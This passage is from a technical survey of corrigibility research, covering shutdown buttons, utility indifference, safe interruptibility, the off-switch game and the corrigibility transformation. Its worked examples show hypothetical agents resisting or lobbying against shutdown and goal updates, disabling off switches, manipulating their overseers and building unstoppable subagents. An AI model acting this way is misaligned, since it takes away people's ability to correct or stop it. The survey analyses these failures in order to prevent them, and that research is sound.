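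Holtman argues that the problem with successors comes partly from how Soares and colleagues modelled the agent. Their utility function sits outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the world. Suppose a normal run is worth 10 and obeying the button is worth 20. After a press, the agent gets 20 + 10 − 20 = 10. If it has let something corrupt its shutdown reward, so that its conduct after a press is worth only 15 by the original standard, it gets 15 + 10 − 20 = 5, so it protects the part of itself that obeys the button.

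This doesn't extend to the tools it will need. If a machine breaks, the agent earns less after a press, but the amount the compensation subtracts falls by the same amount, as it did with the construction machinery. In one simulation, the equipment for electric cars was going to fail at the tenth step unless the agent gave up a single car to save it. The agent let the equipment fail, so it built electric cars for three steps after the press and then could build nothing.

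Holtman adds a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain whatever it needs for a minimally successful shutdown, and enforces it with a penalty. The agent loses 10,000 in any state from which an agent with the shutdown reward could earn less than 5. With the penalty, the agent saved the equipment. It also chose a stoppable subagent to run a second assembly line, whereas without the penalty it had been indifferent between a stoppable and an unstoppable one at the same price. But the shutdown reward counts only finished cars, so nothing discourages the agent from building an unstoppable subagent that makes petrol engines. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer subagents they can redirect, since their own subgoals may change. That is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof. Like other such penalties, this one covers only what its designer thought to measure.

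Holtman does prove that the agent acts like a maximiser of the normal reward (with the penalty included) before the button is pressed, and like a maximiser of the shutdown reward afterwards. The first version of the proof requires that the agent can always preserve its reward function, and that neither the rewards nor the physics of the world depend on which reward function is stored in the agent.

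Holtman learned why the last assumption matters by trying to drop it. The agent could build a device that reads the agent's reward function and sabotages car production if it finds only the shutdown reward there. The real agent's function combines both rewards, so the device never goes off. But the agent calculates its compensation from a hypothetical case in which it has only the shutdown reward, and there the device does go off. If that reduces the subtracted amount from 20 to 5, the agent gets 20 + 10 − 5 = 25 after a press, and it starts lobbying for one. A revised formula prevents this by making the real and hypothetical agents look the same to anything inside the world.

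Both versions still rely on the first assumption, which an outsider can break. In another simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars if it deleted its compensation. The agent accepted for six cars. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its own reward function, it required 5,006. A higher penalty would raise this number further, but Holtman warns that the agent might then divert resources to protecting itself from giant meteorites, and would give in to even a feeble threat to alter its reward function.

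Holtman's agent also bets differently. It correctly predicts that the button will be pressed but ignores that its own goal will change. Holtman therefore points out that it isn't quite accurate to describe the agent as believing that nobody will ever press the button. Offered the paperclip bet with a 99% chance of a press, it would expect to lose about 990,000 paperclips, so it would decline. According to the impossibility proof, an agent that bets sanely can't have weak indifference, and Holtman's agent doesn't have it. If it already held the bet, it would spend resources to keep people away from the button.

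### An input terminal

A simulation in Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) contains a case of the same kind. The paper replaces the button with an input terminal, through which people can upload a new reward function as often as they like. The agent gets compensation at every upload. The designers don't have to define a safe shutdown before they switch the agent on, because they can later upload a definition that suits the circumstances. Holtman proves that the agent always takes the action that would be best if the current reward function were permanent. It is also indifferent to who controls future uploads, as long as the signal inside its processor affects the rest of the world only through its actions.

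In the car factory, people upload a reward for electric cars after the sixth step. In a second version of this world, if the agent goes on making petrol cars for three more steps, they conclude that it is broken and attack the factory. The real agent would switch to electric cars at once, so the attack never comes. But the agent plans as if its present goal were permanent, in which case the attack would come soon after the upload, so it lobbies to delay the upload. Holtman saw this at medium levels of lobbying power, from 0.4 to 0.8 steps of delay per attempt, but not at 0.3 or below or at 1 or above. Holtman finds it encouraging that the lobbying disappeared in the more powerful agents. A stronger agent can delay the attack itself, so it has less reason to delay the upload, but this may be peculiar to the example.

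The agent satisfies every formal property Holtman required and still lobbies. These properties make it indifferent to the upload itself, but not to what people do as a result.

Planning as if the goal were permanent also causes more ordinary problems, which Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". If the agent can expand its petrol assembly line at the sixth step, it stops production to do so, and the upload arrives before it has used the new equipment. Holtman compares it to a government agency that keeps granting subsidies under the old rules until the new ones take effect, even if everyone there knows that the subsidies don't work. The comparison is apt because officials who don't use their budget to fight a change of policy are easier to control. The agent also skips maintenance on equipment that only a later goal would need, unless the designers add a penalty to each reward function they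 upload.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Holtman describes an agent whose goal is to make people happy. After it exploits a loophole in the definition of happiness, its owners use the terminal to upload a new definition that no longer counts people who are smiling because of drugs. They can only do this if the first loophole leaves them able to use the terminal.

### What interrupted learners learn

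All these agents know how their world works and calculate the best policy. An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong addressed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their example is a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. Fetching is more important, but when it rains, people stop the robot and bring it in. The robot may learn from this that going outside brings less reward.

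Suppose that sorting earns 6 and fetching 10, and that people interrupt half the trips, which then earn nothing. Two standard learning methods give different results:

- *Sarsa* estimates the value of a situation from the action that the agent actually takes next. Half the time that action is the forced return, so a trip comes to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the robot stays inside.
- *Q-learning* uses the value of the best available next action, whether or not the agent takes it. The best action outside is to pick up the box, so a trip is worth 10 and the robot keeps going out.

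Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as if there would be no further interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions, and that a small change makes Sarsa so too. One condition is that the agent still explores, so the interruptions can't be too reliable too early. The interruption must also override the agent's choice of action. If the robot sees it as just something that happens outdoors, such as a dead battery, Q-learning arrives at 5 as well.

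The result concerns the bias that interruptions introduce into learning. If disabling the button earned reward for some other reason, a safely interruptible agent would still learn to disable it. The definition also doesn't require the agent to build subagents that people can interrupt.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The repairs so far remove particular incentives. Carey and Everitt start from the other end and ask what an agent has to do for a shutdown button to protect people. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

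- *Obedience.* If the human requested shutdown, in any circumstances, the agent and everything it has built would shut down.
- *Vigilance.* The agent acts in such a way that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, continuing would be worse for them than stopping.
- *Caution.* Shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave the human worse off than some neutral level.

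The last condition excludes an agent that makes itself indispensable. If switching the agent off would black out a city, even an attentive person may never ask for a shutdown.

Together the conditions guarantee that the human is, on average, no worse off than the neutral level. If continuing would be worse than stopping, vigilance means the human requests shutdown, and obedience means the agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Either way, the human does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down is no worse than neutral. The guarantee holds whatever the agent's motives, even if it doesn't know what the human wants. Carey and Everitt admit that this leaves room for some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer and talk its user into giving it more computing power, as long as the user was better off overall.

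Utility indifference falls short of this standard. At best, it makes the agent obey the requests that people actually make, and only if the agent's best plan for its normal goal leaves the human vigilant and shutdown possible. Causal indifference has a weaker requirement, that some plan allows the agent to obey, and the agent will then choose such a plan by itself. It can achieve full obedience, but it also relies on the human being vigilant.

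In an example from their appendix, both methods fail. A person wants the agent to shut down half the time, and asks for it honestly unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation earns the agent more when no request comes, so an agent using either method manipulates. It then obeys every request it gets, but the person sometimes fails to ask when they should. Their expected utility is −1/4, which is lower than if the agent had shut down. The agent manipulates the person for this gain rather than to avoid shutdown, and the failure to ask is a side effect.

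Carey and Everitt propose maximising the normal reward subject to the three conditions. This works by definition if any policy meets them. But vigilance and caution both refer to what is good for the human, and designers who could specify that exactly could have made it the agent's goal. Carey and Everitt raise this objection themselves, but hope that approximations will be enough, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits in front of the human, or penalties for actions with large or irreversible effects.

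The table compares the repairs on the three original failures, together with the main condition each depends on.

| Method | Machines that don't stop | Pressing the button after bad luck | Bets on a press | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation formula | builds them for any gain | gains by it | bets against a press at any odds | some chance of no press |
| Effective disbelief | builds them for any gain | can't influence the event | bets against the event at any odds | an unriggable event |
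| Causal indifference | avoids them if the shutdown function penalises them enough | gains nothing | uses fixed weights, not the real odds | people stay vigilant |
| Holtman's layer and terminal | avoids only those that a penalty covers | gains nothing, but doesn't avoid it | uses the real odds, and may then try to influence the press | the agent can preserve its reward function |
| Safe interruptibility | not covered | not covered | not covered | interruptions override actions, and exploration continues |
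| Maximising under Carey and Everitt's conditions | ruled out by obedience | no compensation to gain | uses the real odds | a measure of what is good for the human |

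## Making the agent uncertain about its goal

All the agents so far knew their goals exactly, so a correction taught them nothing about those goals, and the designers had to set the payoffs so that the agents were indifferent to it. A group at Berkeley instead proposed an agent that tries to serve the human's goal without being sure what that goal is. When the human tries to switch it off, the agent has evidence that its plan is a bad one, and so a reason to accept the correction.

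### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce this idea to a game with one or two moves. The agent has a plan that is worth some amount U to the human. The human knows U, and the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first and has three options:

- *Act.* It carries out the plan without letting the human stop it, for instance by disabling its off switch. The payoff is U.
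- *Switch itself off.* The payoff is 0.
- *Defer.* It announces the plan and waits. The human lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

The payoff is the same for both players, because the agent's utility function is the human's.

A rational human approves the plan if U is positive and switches the agent off if U is negative. Deferring therefore always brings the larger of U and 0, and the agent expects E[max(U, 0)]. Without the human's answer, it has to choose once for all cases, and the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its expectation can't be less than E[U] or less than 0:

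E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So deferring is always optimal, and it is the only optimal choice if the agent thinks U might be positive and might be negative (Theorem 1).

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

This agent is VNM-coherent, since it maximises the expected value of a single utility function, and it needs no compensation for being switched off. It also has a positive reason not to manipulate the human. Deferring would be worth only 2 if the agent talked the human into approving everything, and 0 if it talked the human into rejecting everything. Utility indifference could only make honesty and manipulation equally good, unless manipulation carried some penalty. Here honesty is 4 points better even without such a penalty, because an answer that the agent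 has dictated carries no information about U. Thornley's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns tampering that changes only the chance of a press. In the off-switch game, tampering also stops the press from depending on the value of the plan.

The agent gains by waiting only if shutdown depends on U. If lightning shut the agent down half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth 1 and acting 2, so the agent would act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent that treats the human as this kind of random event never gains by deferring. At best it is indifferent, which they compare with the indifference that Soares and colleagues arrived at.

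The game is a small case of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a framework that the same group introduced in 2016. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from someone's behaviour to the goal that would explain it. In CIRL, a human and an agent both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the agent has to learn it from what the human does. Later authors use the broader term *assistance games*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a babysitting robot with instructions to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire and the mother is barricading the door. A robot with a fixed goal tries to get past her, but a robot in an assistance game concludes that she doesn't want the children to go. (Thorstad's argument that a shutdown request is evidence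 of danger depends on the same effect.)

Theorem 1 rests on a number of assumptions:

- The agent's distribution over U is a reasonable one, and what it calls U really is the value to the human.
- The human knows U and never makes a mistake.
- The human's answer is the only way to find out about U.
- Asking is free, and the game is played once.
- The agent maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

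### Humans who make mistakes

If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, deferring in the example is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. Acting is worth 2, so deferring is better only when *e* is below 0.4. For an agent that is 95% sure the plan is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so deferring is better only when *e* is below 0.05.

| Confidence that the plan is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect human | Error rate at which the agent stops deferring |
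|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

The agent defers less as it learns, and this can happen quickly. Suppose the human errs one time in ten, and the agent starts out 60% confident that its proposed action is right. If it asks and the human approves, Bayes' rule raises its confidence to 93%, and the highest error rate at which it would still defer drops to about 0.07. It would then act without consulting a second, equally reliable person. Skipping that check is sensible only if the agent's beliefs are sound and people don't change their minds about U.

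An agent that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human, so deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational, and even then acting on the human's behalf would be just as good (Corollary 1). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an agent should sometimes refuse to defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

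They also analyse a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The human approves the plan with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, the human makes the wrong decision about 12% of the time when the plan is worth 10 or −10, and about 45% of the time when it is worth 1 or −1. If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative (Theorem 2) is

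Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the human's decision responds to U, and C is the event that the human overrules what the agent would have done alone. The first term is what the agent gains because the overruling depends on U, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty about U. The second term is what the agent would lose if the overruling were unrelated to U.

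A designer might therefore want to make the agent less certain than the evidence warrants, but the agent may then defer when acting would be better. Suppose the human errs 20% of the time and the evidence supports 95% confidence. Acting is worth 9 and deferring 7.5. An agent kept at 60% confidence will defer, and lose 1.5 on average. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss was larger when the agent had more plans to choose from, because an agent that is too unsure of what people want also proposes the wrong plan.

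Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the normal distribution and the formula for human error. They found that, for any belief about U and any pattern of mistakes, the agent needs only five numbers to decide what to do: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each of those two cases. They treated a fallible human as a rational one who sometimes has the opposite utility function, so that standard game theory applies.

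Acting can beat deferring only if the human sometimes blocks good plans. The agent does better to defer when the losses the human prevents outweigh the gains the human prevents. In the 60% example, a careless human who approves 95% of good plans but stops only 30% of bad ones prevents 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 of loss and 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 of gain, so the agent defers. An overcautious human who stops every bad plan but approves only 30% of good ones prevents 4 of loss and 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 of gain, so the agent acts without deferring.

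The agent also stops asking when the delay or the use of the human's time outweighs the benefit of an answer. At 95% confidence, even a perfect human's answer adds only 0.5. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, vary three of the assumptions (one round, a rational human and free feedback) and find that minor changes to any of them can produce an agent that isn't corrigible. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since partial corrigibility may still prevent the worst outcomes. Competition can also discourage asking, if a rival system gains ground while this one waits for an answer. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study whether agents that would each defer alone still do so together, and *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also extends the game to several agents.

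### Agents that know things the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows U and everything the agent knows, but a capable agent will often have information the human lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the agent each see part of the situation. They still share a payoff, and the human is still rational. The problem is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

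In their main example, someone wants to delete some files. The operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which. The agent has a piece of code that was written for one version or the other, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
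| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. With version 1.0, running the code has an average payoff of −1, so the human refuses. With version 2.0, the average is +2, so the human agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human then knows that any code the agent asks about is modern, and refuses with version 1.0 but agrees with version 2.0. This raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well, so the best agent sometimes acts without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.

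At the extremes the results are what one would expect. If the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows, always deferring is optimal, and if the agent knows everything relevant that the human knows, never deferring is optimal. A designer might infer that telling the human more makes the agent defer more. Garber and colleagues disprove this with a variant in which there are three equally likely versions and two types of code:

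| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2, the pair does best when the agent always asks and the human agrees only on version 2.0, which gives a payoff of 1. If the human can see the full number, the agent should ask less often, even though the human knows more. It should run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which the human refuses on version 1.0 and accepts on the other two. This raises the payoff to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the agent always asked.

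This happens because each question the agent asks is also a signal to the human. With better information, the agent and the human can choose a better set of cases in which to run the code, and running it in those cases may require the agent to ask more often or less often. Giving the agent less information can also make it defer less, and so can letting it send messages. In one construction, adding one possible message turns an agent that always waits into one that almost never does. Some of these effects persist even when the human infers nothing from being asked, so signalling is only part of the explanation.

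One could reply that none of this is a problem, since the policies are by definition the best ones for the human. Garber and colleagues answer that a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about, for reasons like those that Abel and colleagues gave for rewards. People might want to keep the final say even where it lowers the payoff. (*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that an agent with a separate priority on deference is corrigible in a single round of this game.)

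### Learning and deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved that an expected-utility maximiser who is certain to update by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by getting free information before a decision. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) finds that some agents don't value free information and that others value it but don't defer to the human.

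Agents of the first kind include those that give extra weight to the worst case and those that use ranges of probability instead of single numbers. Both may refuse free evidence because it might mislead them. Decision theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes drop the independence axiom. The axioms made corrigibility harder to get in TurnTrout's environment, but here they help, and a designer who abandons them to make an agent more cautious may make it less willing to ask. Neth adds that even an ordinary maximiser can rationally turn down free information in some situations if it thinks there is any chance it will update incorrectly. A realistic agent should allow for that chance, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical machine can malfunction.

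The second kind of failure can occur simply because the human's signal is unreliable. Neth adapts an example from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, in which an assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But she may misjudge her own wishes or lie, or Rob may mishear her. If the answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

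Rob still satisfies all of Good's conditions, so hearing Alice's answer can't lower Rob's expected payoff. Giving her the decision can lower it, because Rob would then have to obey her. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7, while hearing her answer and then deciding freely is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of what she said.

Rob may be right to ignore Alice's refusals. At a 2% error rate, only about 16% of them are mistakes, but a mistaken refusal loses Alice 45 on average, while a genuine one saves her only 5. Neth accepts this if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because it spared designers from having to write down the right reward function. If whether the agent defers depends on its initial distribution over rewards, they have to get that distribution right instead, and there is no reason to think this is easier.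 They also can't safely build in the belief that people never send misleading signals, because the agent would then be bad at negotiation and many other tasks. Neth concedes that Rob might defer nearly always, but worries that the exceptions could include irreversible actions, such as a climate project that permanently turns the sky orange.

### When the agent is wrong about what it is learning

A faulty starting point can make the human's answers irrelevant, as well as making the agent overconfident. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* gives an example with a single programming error. The agent can choose a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky plan therefore brings either 2 or −50. In one out of ten copies of the agent, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus.

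The faulty copy calculates that the risky plan is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it chooses the risky plan whatever the human tells it about θ, even though it updates correctly on that information. Half of the faulty copies face θ = 1 and lose 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5 per agent. Since no run can gain more than 2, the expected result is negative however the human behaves. A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty copy expects more from carrying on.

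If the programmers instead force the agent to obey a shutdown command, the human can order the safe plan and shut down any copy that does something else. Nine copies in ten are good and yield 1 each, while the faulty one yields 0, so the average is 0.9. But if the faulty copy can avoid the place where the human can give that command, it will, and the losses return.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* also considers a safeguard in which the agent obeys for a trial period while checking how well it predicts the human's orders. If it predicts them badly, it defers from then on. This catches some errors, but not those of an agent whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, because that agent's predictions look perfect. The paper recommends a separate shutdown module that is small enough for programmers to verify and works even if everything else is wrong. This seems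 the right standard for an emergency switch, since people will need it mainly when something else has already failed. The paper also recommends giving the agent a slight incentive to keep the module, but this brings back the problems of the compensation formula.

Soares and colleagues made a more general form of the objection before the off-switch game existed. An agent that is uncertain about its goal needs some rule for learning the goal from evidence, and it has no reason to let anyone correct that rule. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and expect to steer it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent will willingly investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it will resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging them.

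### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky objects that any deference the agent shows is temporary, and that the agent can foresee this. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument with an agent that has three candidates for the true utility function and believes that humans know which is right. When the agent begins to act on the first candidate, the programmers move towards the shutdown button. The agent concludes that the first candidate is wrong and assigns a 50% probability to each of the other two.

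An agent that is uncertain about its goal might accept shutdown. Suppose there are two equally likely candidate goals, and the agent could achieve 10 by the right one if it knew which it was. A plan designed for one candidate is worth 0 by the other, so guessing is worth 5 on average. Suppose a compromise between the two is also worth 5. If humans left to themselves would achieve 6 by whichever goal is right, shutting down is the best of these options, even though humans are less capable than the agent. The argument works best when there are many candidates that conflict with each other. If the only candidates were making paperclips and making staples, an agent that made half of each would probably do better than humans by either goal.

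But the agent can also avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which candidate is right, and then pursue that one. This is worth 10, minus any utility lost by studying them. The agent therefore resists shutdown while it is still uncertain, because it expects to resolve the uncertainty later.

The same option undermines the off-switch game. In the first example, with a human who errs one time in ten, deferring is worth 5. If the agent can disable the switch and discover U another way, it gets 6, minus any utility it loses in finding out. In the model, pressing the switch is the only source of information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation.

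Arbital argues that stopping the agent from expecting to learn would also fail. The agent defers because it thinks human behaviour depends on the true utility function, which would let it learn the function by watching humans. Without that dependence, the agent has no reason to defer. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't affect behaviour either, because the agent averages over it. An agent that could never learn more about the 60–40 plan would treat it as worth 2 and carry it out.

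In the long run, the agent behaves as if it had a fixed utility function, the one its learning rule arrives at once it has all the evidence. Nobody needs to shut the agent down unless that function is wrong, and in that case the agent resists correction of both its conduct and its learning rule. Arbital suggests that a solution would need an agent which believes that, however it reasons about its goal, it will end up wrong unless it shuts down. Nobody has yet worked out how to formalise such a belief without the agent treating it as one more piece of evidence.

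Astral Codex Ten printed an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about making an agent uncertain about its goal. Its summary of the problem describes an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Humans try to stop the agent by arguing that it doesn't know which colour that is. The agent asks them, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

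Russell thought the example misrepresented the proposal. An agent could be certain that people want paperclips only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero, which they should never do. He also pointed out that "keep observing" is itself a plan. Unless the agent is sure that observing is harmless and that the human would allow it, the theorem applies to that plan too, and the agent should ask first. If the agent's utility function ended up only slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of what was possible, they would probably still be far better off than without the agent.

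Yudkowsky answered that the agent will stop asking once further evidence isn't worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. It can foresee that point and protect itself beforehand. He expects any learning rule people now know how to state to settle far from human values. He agreed that learning values is easier than writing them down, and that a perfect learning rule would produce an agent people could safely leave in charge. But an agent that learns values still wouldn't let anyone edit its learning rule, so a programmer who had left out one line of code couldn't add it later.

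According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell's "keep observing" reply is sound for an agent whose initial beliefs include the truth as a possibility. Such an agent asks while its ignorance could do harm, and if it later refuses a shutdown, that is because the shutdown would be a mistake by the humans' own standards. The reply doesn't help with an agent like the one with the sign error, which also expects its choices to be good for people. That agent takes the human's objection as evidence about which of several wrong goals to pursue.

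## Rewarding actions as if corrections could be refused

An agent with a sign error in its goal needs correction more than most, but making it uncertain about the goal doesn't get it to accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto (October 2025, accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML for 2026), describes a method meant to turn any goal, however misguided, into a corrigible version of itself. The designers first give the agent the option to refuse corrections.

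### Four steps

Call the original goal G. The transformation works like this:

1. Every action comes in two versions. In one, the agent refuses any shutdown request or other update that arrives while it is acting, and in the other it accepts. Refusing is free. *defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson's Alignment Forum post about the method, compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button.
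2. For each action, the agent estimates how much it could expect to achieve by G if it took the action and refused all updates.
3. It receives this estimate as its reward as soon as it has chosen the action, whether it chose to refuse or to accept. It gives no weight to later rewards, so γ is 0.
4. It gets a small bonus δ for choosing the accepting version.

As a formula, the new reward is

R(a, refuse) = Q(a, refuse)

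R(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + δ

where Q is the *action-value* under G, meaning the expected discounted total from taking the action and then continuing in the best way for G.

Hudson illustrates this with a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The direct way to the goal square crosses a tile that may send a shutdown request. The agent can first make a detour to press a button that disables the tile. Suppose that reaching the goal directly is worth 10, that the detour lowers this to 9, and that the tile sends its request half the time, so that an agent which accepts requests can expect only 5. With δ at 0.5, the values are:

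| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go direct, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Go direct, accept | 5 | 10.5 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The option in the second row was the worst under the original goal and is now the best. Pressing the button scores lower because its only effect was to prevent a shutdown, which the agent could do simply by refusing. Refusing also scores lower, because accepting earns 0.5 more for the same move.

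Every accepting action earns the bonus, so a larger δ wouldn't change where the agent goes. The bonus also gives the agent no reason to seek shutdown, because the agent earns it for being willing to accept a request, whether or not one arrives.

The zero weight on later rewards is essential. An agent that added these rewards up would collect about 10 at every step while it kept running, and would lose all of that by shutting down. The first step of the transformation is also essential. If the designers skipped it and rewarded each action with its original action-value, even an agent that ignored later rewards would press the button, because 9 is more than 5.

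### The coin toss again

In the coin toss that Soares and colleagues used against the compensation formula, the agent gained by building an arm that pressed the agent's shutdown button on tails. The transformed agent values each action by what it would get if it refused to shut down. If it just watches the toss, that value is 5, the average of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it builds the arm and the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, but the agent's value is calculated as if it refused to shut down, so it is still 0. Building the arm is therefore also worth 5, minus the effort of building it.

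So the agent no longer has a motive to manage the news, because refusing is its own action and happens equally often on heads and on tails, unlike the button going unpressed. Hudson stresses that the agent can really refuse and doesn't have to imagine a world in which it could. Its beliefs can therefore stay accurate.

If a press is likely, the transformed agent also declines the paperclip bet, since it expects to lose far more paperclips than it could win, even if it refuses to shut down. But if the bet depended on whether the agent actually shut down, the agent would accept it at any odds, because its estimate assumes that it never shuts down. And if it already held the original bet, it would have a reason to keep people away from the button, because refusing a request lets it go on working but doesn't undo the request's other effects.

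### What the main theorem guarantees

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions in every state would stay the same even if updates sent through designated channels were certain not to take effect in some or all states. An agent with a corrigible goal never chooses an action in order to prevent or cause such an update.

The original goal fails the test in the gridworld because, if the tile's requests had no effect, going direct and accepting would be worth 10 instead of 5 and would become one of the best actions. The transformed goal passes, and the proof is essentially that its rewards depend only on what happens when the agent refuses, in which case updates already have no effect.

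In practice, the agent accepts updates because the bonus δ is positive, not because its goal meets the definition of corrigible. If the designers set δ to −0.5, the agent would refuse every update, but its best actions still wouldn't depend on whether updates take effect, so its goal would still count as corrigible.

The main theorem also establishes that, until the first request arrives, the transformed agent does as well by G's standard as an agent that has G, provided the world treats the two alike. The transformed agent may do better than an agent that has G but cannot refuse corrections, since that agent would have made the detour and ended up with 9. A further result is that no other corrigible goal does better by G's standard when updates are certain not to take effect. If people treat the two agents differently, Hudson expects them to be more willing to cooperate with the corrigible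 one.

The theorem doesn't make the original goal any safer. Hudson's example is a paperclip maximiser that someone can stop partway through a takeover by saying "please stop". The agent will be content to stop, but by then it will have started the takeover, and people have to notice in time. The transformation provides only one of Carey and Everitt's three conditions, obedience. Hudson leaves the other two, vigilance and caution, to whoever writes the original goal.

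### What has to be true of the refusal

The proof covers what Hudson calls *basic* goals, which depend on the outside world and the agent's actions but not on which goal the agent has. Wanting paperclips is a basic goal, but wanting to remain someone who wants paperclips isn't. The transformation can remove the practical reasons an agent with the second goal has for resisting an update, but the agent still values having its present goal for its own sake.

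Blocking updates also has to lose the agent some reward. If the detour lost it nothing, pressing the button would be worth 10 and the agent might do it. Hudson advises building the channels so that disrupting them loses the agent reward. Holtman gave the same answer for the car factory, and it has the same weakness when the channel is a person.

Refusals may sometimes fail. If one in ten does, going direct and refusing is worth 9.5, which is still more than 9. If more than one in five fails, the agent does better by pressing the button. Hudson suggests that the agent could estimate what it would get if it refused *and* the refusal worked, which restores the full 10. However, this is harmless only if failures are rare, because it brings back a little of the problem with the coin. With the arm in place, refusals can fail only on tails, so considering only the cases without a failure makes heads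 slightly more likely. At a failure rate of one in ten, the arm is worth 5/0.95, or about 5.26, compared with 5 for watching. If every refusal failed, the arm would be worth 10, as in the original formula.

Even if a refusal works, people might respond by cutting the power. Suppose they would, and that cutting the power isn't one of the designated channels. Refusing is then worth about 5, like accepting, but pressing the button to prevent any request is still worth 9. The transformed agent therefore presses the button, even though it would have obeyed a request, so nobody would have cut the power. Similarly, Holtman's agent lobbied because it planned for an attack that would happen only if it failed to change its behaviour. To avoid this, the designers need people who will tolerate refusals, at least while the agent is learning what refusals lead to.

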